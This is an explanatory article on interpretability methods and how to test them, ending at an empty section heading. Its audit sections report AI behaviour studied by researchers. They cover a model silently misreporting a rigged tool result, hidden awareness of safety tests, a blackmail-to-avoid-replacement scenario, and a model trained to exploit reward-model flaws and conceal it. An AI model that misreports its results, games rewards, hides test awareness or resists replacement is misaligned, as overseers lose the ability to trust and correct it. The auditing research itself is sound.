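In introspection experiments, researchers create a known internal state by adding the direction that represents a concept, such as "ocean", to a model's activations. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The conversation never mentions the ocean, so the model can't get the answer from the text. In October 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding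 more narrowly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, writing that models can sometimes report the content of a direction that researchers have added.

Even a correct report needs careful interpretation, because adding the "ocean" direction makes the word "ocean" more likely in almost any answer. Naming the concept is therefore weaker evidence than reporting something unusual before any related word has appeared. A model that correctly reports an artificial pattern may also still give unfaithful everyday explanations, as the 36 + 59 example shows.

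### Activation oracles

Models become much better at describing activations when researchers train them to do it. An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation from another model and a question about it, then answers in words. A researcher could ask which language a passage is written in, or whether the other model has detected that it is being tested.

Researchers train the oracle on questions about conversations where they already know the answers. In one example, a user tells an assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The researchers record an activation from later in the conversation, ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. The oracle sees only the activation and the question, so it has to learn to extract the answer from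 the activation.

Many oracles are first trained on an easier task. In PastLens, for example, the model receives an activation and learns to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens that came before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without this kind of preliminary training, and found that it helped. But an oracle trained on too many PastLens examples, two or three million, responded to some questions by attempting to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering.

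Rewording a question to their oracles could also shift a test score by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles sometimes gave confident but invented answers. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so a better-trained oracle might invent fewer answers.

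The underlying difficulty is that an oracle can learn only from activations whose contents somebody already knows, and those do not need explaining. The wording of a question can also influence the oracle's answer. If the bank's engineer asks whether the network represents an applicant as Russian, the oracle could answer yes only because that is a likely reply.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

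Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both problems by removing the questions and the known answers. They train a model to describe an activation in such a way that another model can rebuild the activation from the description. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. The Anthropic version, the natural language autoencoder, works like this:

1. The researchers run the model they want to study on a large body of text and record the activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
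2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads z and produces its own estimate of the activation. It never sees h or the original text.
4. The researchers compare the estimate with h and train both copies to make the difference smaller.

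In symbols, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its numbers to reduce the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error depends on it only through the words it happens to choose. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

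The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder's error is 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Plain copies of the model have never received an activation in place of a word and write nonsense when given one, so training can't start from them. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text cut off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Training both copies on these guesses brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the guesses, some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helps keep the text readable.

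### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named the right language long before the model used it.

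The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The evidence is strong because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about something outside the network, which the search could easily have proved wrong.

In another case, the model had to use a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A circuit-tracing graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente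 and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The graph can't confirm that the model had no such plan.

Editing a description tests this more directly. In the rhyme about a hungry rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description at the line break. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added change was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

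A second experiment rules out the possibility that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edited words contain no numbers, so the descriptions had evidently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

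### Unmentioned awareness of tests

The audit also looked for signs that the model knew when it was in a safety test, because a model that knows might behave well only for the test and might not mention this in its chain of thought. In one test, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a description of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

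To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model check them for references to a test. They counted a response if at least one description contained such a reference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of cases showed awareness of being tested when the test was whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it was in a test. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

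Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the falls could have been due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also moved the measure in the expected direction.

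These checks support comparisons between tests but not the percentages themselves, which depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did, because the randomly chosen tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model expressed suspicion.

### The deliberately misaligned model

Researchers can test whether the descriptions help an investigator by using a benchmark with a known answer. The target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting supposed flaws in reward models. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 such flaws, then taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores when they included chocolate.

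The auditor was an AI agent that could question the target and use tools. It succeeded if it established in its report that the target had learned about the flaws as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

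The autoencoder's own training text contained none of the invented documents, so it wasn't just retrieving them. But the researchers started it from a copy of the misaligned model, as an auditor of a commercial model would, and that copy had learned from the documents.

Two choices probably made the result look better than it would in an unfamiliar case. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for the flaws, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not produce the telling phrases. They also changed an existing grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an autoencoder supplies. They had found that the old rule undervalued such evidence, so the change is defensible, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training,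 which included the invented documents, they did well without the autoencoder and gained nothing from it.

### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of the rabbit poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Errors about the prompt are easy to find because the original text is available, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one.

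Broad claims were accurate more often than precise ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about a named person or thing and 24 per cent of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean royal history, a description might name a chronicle that the text did not mention.

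The researchers found two partial ways to identify true claims. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. In practice, the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with another method.

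All of this concerns claims about the prompt. Nobody can look up whether a model "is planning to mislead the grader", so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown. The verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. Sparse autoencoder features generally agreed with the descriptions, but they tend to be too broad to confirm the details.

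### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor for communicating with each other, which they could do in a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every text about cats and "cat" for every text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn the reversed meanings and rebuild every activation perfectly, while a human reader would be wrong every time.

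To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so little of the information depends on exact words or order. This rules out some codes, but not the one in the cats and dogs example, which would survive translation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested that possibility on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally, and for another they told Claude to make every statement in the starting guesses false. After reinforcement learning, the normal one scored 0.70 for reconstruction and the other 0.68, yet 99.3 per cent of the second one's statements about the text were inaccurate.

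The normal autoencoder was also inaccurate. Its share of accurate statements fell from 21 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6 per cent at the end, even as the reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that its own autoencoders made false claims at a roughly constant rate, while their descriptions gradually improved on tests of whether they were informative. On one of these tests, a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

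This may be partly because most of each description hardly affects the reconstruction. Descriptions usually end with a passage about the last token, and Claude tended to quote that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on these final passages scored 0.67. A reader would naturally focus more on the other passages, which describe the subject and purpose of the text.

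Reinforcement learning did remove some nonsense that the researchers planted. They ended every starting guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, and training gives no incentive to remove it.

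The experiment used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, so the error rates may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more accurate statements despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. That comparison is also evidence against using the score to measure whether statements are true.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's working record is often longer than that.

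### The Jacobian lens

An approach that takes less compute reads an activation as a list of words, without using a second model to write sentences. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix that gives every possible token a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies that matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. It skips the remaining layers, so it can misread an activation that those layers would have changed a lot.

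Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates the effect of the remaining layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, and here each entry shows how much one number near the end of the network would change if one number in the earlier activation changed slightly. The table differs from one piece of text to another, so the researchers average it over a large number of token positions. In simplified form,

$$\bar J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{\ell,i}},\qquad \text{token scores}=U\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

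where h is the activation at layer ℓ, y is the final activation, N is the number of positions and U is the model's own scoring matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens would list "Texas" at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic describes the study that introduced the lens as evidence of a "mental workspace" in Claude for content that doesn't appear in its output.

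The lens's weak point is that it averages over positions with equal weight. Suppose an entry is 0.2 at nine positions and −8 at a tenth, where the gradient is mostly noise. The average is −0.62, so the lens gets even the direction of the effect wrong.

Researchers have since made two corrections. The R-lens replaces the ordinary gradient calculation with layerwise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit for an output back through the network layer by layer. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, keeps that change and sorts the activations at each layer into groups. It calculates a separate table for each group and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. Finally, it filters out spurious tokens.

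The J++ lens's developers, who describe the work as preliminary, found in their tests that it was more reliable than either earlier version at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It still uses a single matrix for each layer, so reading an activation takes a few multiplications, while a natural language autoencoder has to write about 500 tokens. The matrix also can't make up a story, as an autoencoder can. But it produces only separate words, so a reader who sees "test", "grader" and "hide" still has to work out how they are connected.

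## What separates an explanation from understanding, and how is the gap tested?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. An explanation can fall short of this. For example, a researcher may interpret one activation correctly and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

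Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that missed payments raised her estimated risk. This explanation may not match what the network computed. It may be accurate but incomplete, for instance if it omits that missed payments count heavily only for people on low incomes. A different explanation, based on her debts, may fit the network's behaviour equally well. Even if the explanation is faithful, complete and the only one that fits, it describes what drives the network's estimate, which may not be what makes borrowers default.

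Afroogh and colleagues cite an example from Rudin of an explanation that covers too little. A method that highlights image regions was used to explain why a network might label a photograph of a dog as a husky, and then why it might label it as a flute. The two highlighted pictures were almost identical. Even if both were faithful, they left out what made the network score one label higher than the other.

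### Can a simpler account be faithful?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining a black box through a second, simpler model is self-defeating. In their view, if the second model matched the black box completely, there would be nothing left to explain. If the match is incomplete, the relation between the two models is itself obscure, and a third model is needed to explain it. The same problem applies to the third model, so the series either ends in a complete match, which makes it unnecessary, or never ends.

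Neither half of this argument is convincing. If a points table matched the bank's network exactly, the explanation would have succeeded, and the bank could use the table instead of the network. If the match is incomplete, the bank can measure how good it is without a third model by running the table and the network on 10,000 applications and counting how often they disagree.

The argument does contain a real trade-off, because an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds on this point by defining an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the original. Researchers have to specify the questions, the form an explanation may take and how to measure a wrong answer. In simplified form, the error of an explanation e of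 a network f is

$$R(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(f),q(e)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where q is a question, μ says how often each question comes up, and D measures how far the explanation's answer is from the network's.

Suppose an explanation is tested only by asking whether the bank would accept the applicant with various amounts of extra income, up to £5,000. Someone given the explanation "she needs at least £4,000 more" could answer all of these questions correctly. The explanation's error would then be zero, even though it leaves out almost everything the network does and would be useless to a regulator asking about postcodes.

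This reply to Afroogh and colleagues works only if researchers say which questions they mean, and few do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Afroogh and colleagues also note that approximations tend to be least accurate near the point where a decision changes. An applicant whose estimated risk is 26 per cent, just above the bank's limit, is therefore among the most likely to get a wrong explanation, and has the most reason to ask for one.

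### The model's reasons and the world's causes

Karimi argues that the field's questions are all causal. His standard is a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes and a probability distribution for outside influences. Such a model gives the effect of changing a variable and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

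Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model and its decisions. The paper proves that someone with the true causal model can answer all six correctly under standard assumptions, and that someone with a different causal model must get at least one wrong.

The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart. It also requires exact answers. Karimi presents the true model as an ideal to approximate. Even unlimited observations often fit several causal graphs equally well, so researchers may need experiments to choose between them. He also accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

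His position is most useful for separating the network from the world it makes predictions about, which readers of explanations easily confuse. The network is itself a causal system, and its developers know every connection in it. They can run it to find out whether it would accept the applicant if she earned £4,000 more. But they can't learn from the network alone whether the extra income would make her more likely to repay, because that depends on the world outside it.

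A faithful explanation can even highlight a feature unrelated to the outcome. Suppose people who have stayed in their jobs unusually long for their age repay loans more reliably, but age by itself makes no difference. A good network would take an applicant's time in her job and subtract the typical time for her age. Age would then receive a large attribution, and deleting it would make the predictions worse. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here because the network uses it to remove irrelevant variation from time in the job. A loan officer who concluded from the attribution that age affects repayment would be wrong.

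### When either input is enough

Even inside the model, it isn't always clear what counts as a cause. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are. Deleting either input alone, by setting it to 0, leaves the output at 1. A test that deletes one input at a time therefore scores both at zero, although each is sufficient by itself and deleting both would change the output to 0. Similarly, if a bank refused anyone with three missed payments or very high debts, the test would score both factors at zero for an applicant who had both.

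A comparison with a model that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 shows what different tests measure.

| Test, with both inputs at 1 | Scores if either input is enough | Scores if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one input and keep the other | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Start with both at 0 and restore one | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

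Deleting an input tests whether it is necessary for the model's output, and restoring it alone tests whether it is sufficient. The Shapley value averages the results of the two tests, so it can give identical scores to models with different rules. If a model has two inputs, an analyst can tell the rules apart by trying all four combinations, but a model with many inputs has too many combinations to try.

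Large networks contain redundant routes, so when researchers disable one component, later ones can compensate. The disabled component may then look irrelevant even though the network normally uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies this problem, called overdetermination, as a central weakness of tests that disable parts of a network.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also means that more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

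The problem grew with the size of the network, with the median number of explanations rising from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so a language model, which has to do many tasks, might be less ambiguous than these toy networks.

Ambiguity does occur in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this example which country the tower is in. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

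Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone, which is the either-input problem in a trained language model. The count uses the scores of two possible next tokens, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the models write out their answers.

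Circuits that look different may be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance.

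*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found more serious disagreement by varying the method instead of the inputs. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out which person in a sentence receives something, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Fewer than half produced a circuit. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominated and how widely it was spread.

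Pairs of these statements disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38 per cent for randomly chosen circuits. So the method had found something real, but an engineer who ran it once could easily report the opposite of what a colleague found. Unlike the copying circuits, these circuits showed almost no agreement in function beyond chance. The study covers one small model and one task.

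Whether this matters again depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations with different basic quantities make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a model's output can use any account that predicts it well. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs more than that, because disabling one sufficient circuit leaves the others working.

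### Randomising the weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

The equivalent check in AI is to run an explanation method on a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or all at once, and compared the saliency maps before and after. For a simple model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights, so new weights must give a new explanation. If a map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They also compared maps from a properly trained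 network with maps from one trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods they tested fully passed both checks.

Whether a method passes can depend on how researchers compare the maps, because some numerical measures distinguished maps that looked almost the same. It can also depend on the images. If a picture contains only a handwritten zero on an empty background, a map may outline the zero whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation, the best-known failure in the original checks, highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method can therefore fail because of the task used to test it. Passing shows that a method's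 maps depend on the network, but not that they are correct.

### Deleting inputs

Deletion tests remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. As with Shapley values, the removed features have to be replaced with something, and the output may change only because the resulting input is unlike anything in the training data.

How serious this is depends on the type of network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compares ordinary image networks with versions trained on pictures that had half their patches missing. When patches were missing, the two versions behaved very differently if the network was convolutional, which has to process blacked-out pixels, but much the same if it was a vision transformer, which can skip the missing patches. Deletion tests on vision transformers are therefore easier to trust.

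Deleting neurons can mislead in a similar way. In a second experiment, Yavuz had a small language model choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. Researchers would normally take this as good evidence that the 12 neurons matter to the answer, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons produced nearly the same signal for every question, so they held no detectable information about any particular capital.

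A deletion test can also give a clear result that is hard to interpret. Afroogh and colleagues describe a hospital system that chose scanning protocols from doctors' written requests. Deleting the words with the highest attributions made the system perform much worse, which seemed to confirm the explanation. Yet experts found that these words often did not include the clinically decisive ones. The system might have been relying on the wrong words, the explanation method might have misrepresented the system, or the test might have been too narrow to detect a larger group of important words.

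### Retraining after deletion

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed removing the highest-scoring features from every training and test example, training a new network on what was left and measuring how far its accuracy fell. Many popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random choice of features.

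The result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the method explained. If two features are always equal and the original network used only the first, the retrained network could learn to use the second, so even a perfect explanation would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another. Removing features from the highest score downwards leaves those with large negative scores, which count against the network's answer. If the bank's engineer removed only the features that pushed an applicant towards refusal, a new network could still learn much from those that pushed the other way. For integrated gradients on images, Cai and colleagues instead removed the 90 per cent of features with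 the largest scores of either sign. Accuracy then fell 6 per cent below the result for random removal, so the method had identified relevant features after all.

Some researchers recommend reversing the test by keeping only the highest-scoring features and measuring how well a network performs with them. They retrain only the last layer, which keeps the network close to the original and is also about 100 times faster. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a flaw in keeping features. If a method always keeps a bird-shaped region in pictures of birds, the retrained network can recognise the class from the outline alone, even if the pixels inside it are useless.

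### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with a common automatic method, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to judge which tokens activate it. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

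The trained model's features may still be meaningful. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random models, they remained tied to one or a few tokens. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, so a high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

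Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its parts at their random starting values or keeping them close to those values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. One version could still adjust its random directions within a limit, so it did learn something. Even so, if autoencoders with such different features get nearly the same scores, we can't tell from the scores which features the language model uses.

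### Planting a known answer

These tests are easier to interpret when researchers know the right answer, so some build it into the data. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, made artificial data from known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the best of the four autoencoder designs recovered 43 per cent of the features. All four mainly found the most common ones. An autoencoder might therefore miss a code used by only one branch, which the bank's engineer might hope it would reveal.

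A planted answer also helps researchers interpret a negative result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues found no difference in function between circuits for common and rare tokens, their method might have been unable to detect one. To check, they trained small networks to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The method correctly detected that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

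Training a network to follow a rule determines its behaviour, but not necessarily the mechanism behind it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore first disabled groups of components directly and confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups in six of their networks. Planted behaviours may also be simpler or more sharply separated than those that arise in ordinary training. As with the audits of a model with a hidden goal, success shows that a method can find this kind of behaviour, but failure is more informative because the conditions favour the method.

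### What a convincing test would need

Suppose the bank's engineer claims that the network refuses low-income applicants mainly because of missed payments. To test this convincingly, she should write down a specific prediction before running the network, for example that removing one missed payment will lower the estimated risk by at least five points for most applicants earning under £25,000. Her measurement also has to match her claim, which is about the information the network uses. Reading missed payments from the activations with a probe would show only that the information is present.

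She would then need to rule out easier ways of getting the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with what the same method produces on a suitable alternative, such as a network with random weights, and reporting the remaining error and uncertainty. If she has identified neurons that seem to carry the information, she should replace their activations with those from other real applicants, not with zeros. She should test features both singly and in groups, in case debts alone would also have led to refusal. She should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings. If several accounts pass these tests, she should report them all.

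The strongest evidence would come from new cases where the engineer's explanation predicts something a simpler account doesn't. Gao and colleagues had such evidence when their bracket circuit led them to predict that long lists would cause mistakes. At the bank, the engineer might predict that the network will accept a wealthy applicant with four missed payments, when a loan officer would expect a rejection. If the network accepts such people, she has learned something about how it works. She would have to study borrowers to find out whether missed payments make people more likely to default.

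## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The bank's engineer can test an explanation against the network, but a loan officer wants one to help her decide when to overrule the network's advice on an application. Researchers study whether explanations help with such decisions by giving people cases with known answers, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Some participants decide alone, some see the AI's advice, and others see the same advice with an explanation. Researchers have to compare the last two groups to find the effect of the explanation itself.

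Suppose the loan officer judges 70 of 100 old loans correctly by herself, and the AI judges 80 correctly. Each answer is yes or no, so when she rejects wrong advice she gets the case right. With the AI's help, her score is

$$80a+20r$$

where a is the share of right advice she follows and r is the share of wrong advice she rejects. There are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so she beats the AI only if she rejects wrong advice more than four times as readily as right advice. For example, if she rejects 4 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, she scores 86.

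Now suppose she can't tell good advice from bad and rejects a fifth of each. She scores 68, which is worse than she does alone. If an explanation made her trust all the advice more, so that she rejected only a twentieth of each, her score would rise to 77. A study would show a large improvement, but trusting all the advice more can never take her past 80, which the bank could get by using the AI alone. A persuasive explanation could even lower the score of the officer who got 86, to 83 if it left her rejecting 1 right answer and 4 wrong ones.

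### What the large reviews found

In an early meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) statistically pooled results from nine articles and found no significant benefit from explanations over AI predictions alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of these experiments, people chose between fixed options after seeing an AI's output.

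Haag (2026) looked specifically at explanations in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, using 27 articles on classification tasks. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) returned to the broader question in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers, extracted the numbers, and will keep adding new studies.

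All the effects below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores between people.

| Review | Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | AI advice with explanation, against no help | 0.52 |
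| Haag, 2026 | AI advice with explanation, against AI advice only | 0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with generative AI, against people alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |

The 0.09 is the best available estimate of what explanations add. If loan officers' scores typically differed by about 10 cases in 100, an effect of this size would mean roughly one more correct case per 100. The estimate may be too high. Haag found an effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

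The 2024 review also found that explanations made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. How good people were at the task mattered far more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they were right 90 per cent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone managed only 55 per cent, and together they managed 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. People who know a subject well are probably also better at recognising bad advice about it.

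In the 2026 update, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. These experiments may also have differed from those without explanations in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow a stronger AI would also increase their gain over working alone. By contrast, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results relative both to people working alone and to whichever of the two did better alone.

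### Right advice and wrong advice

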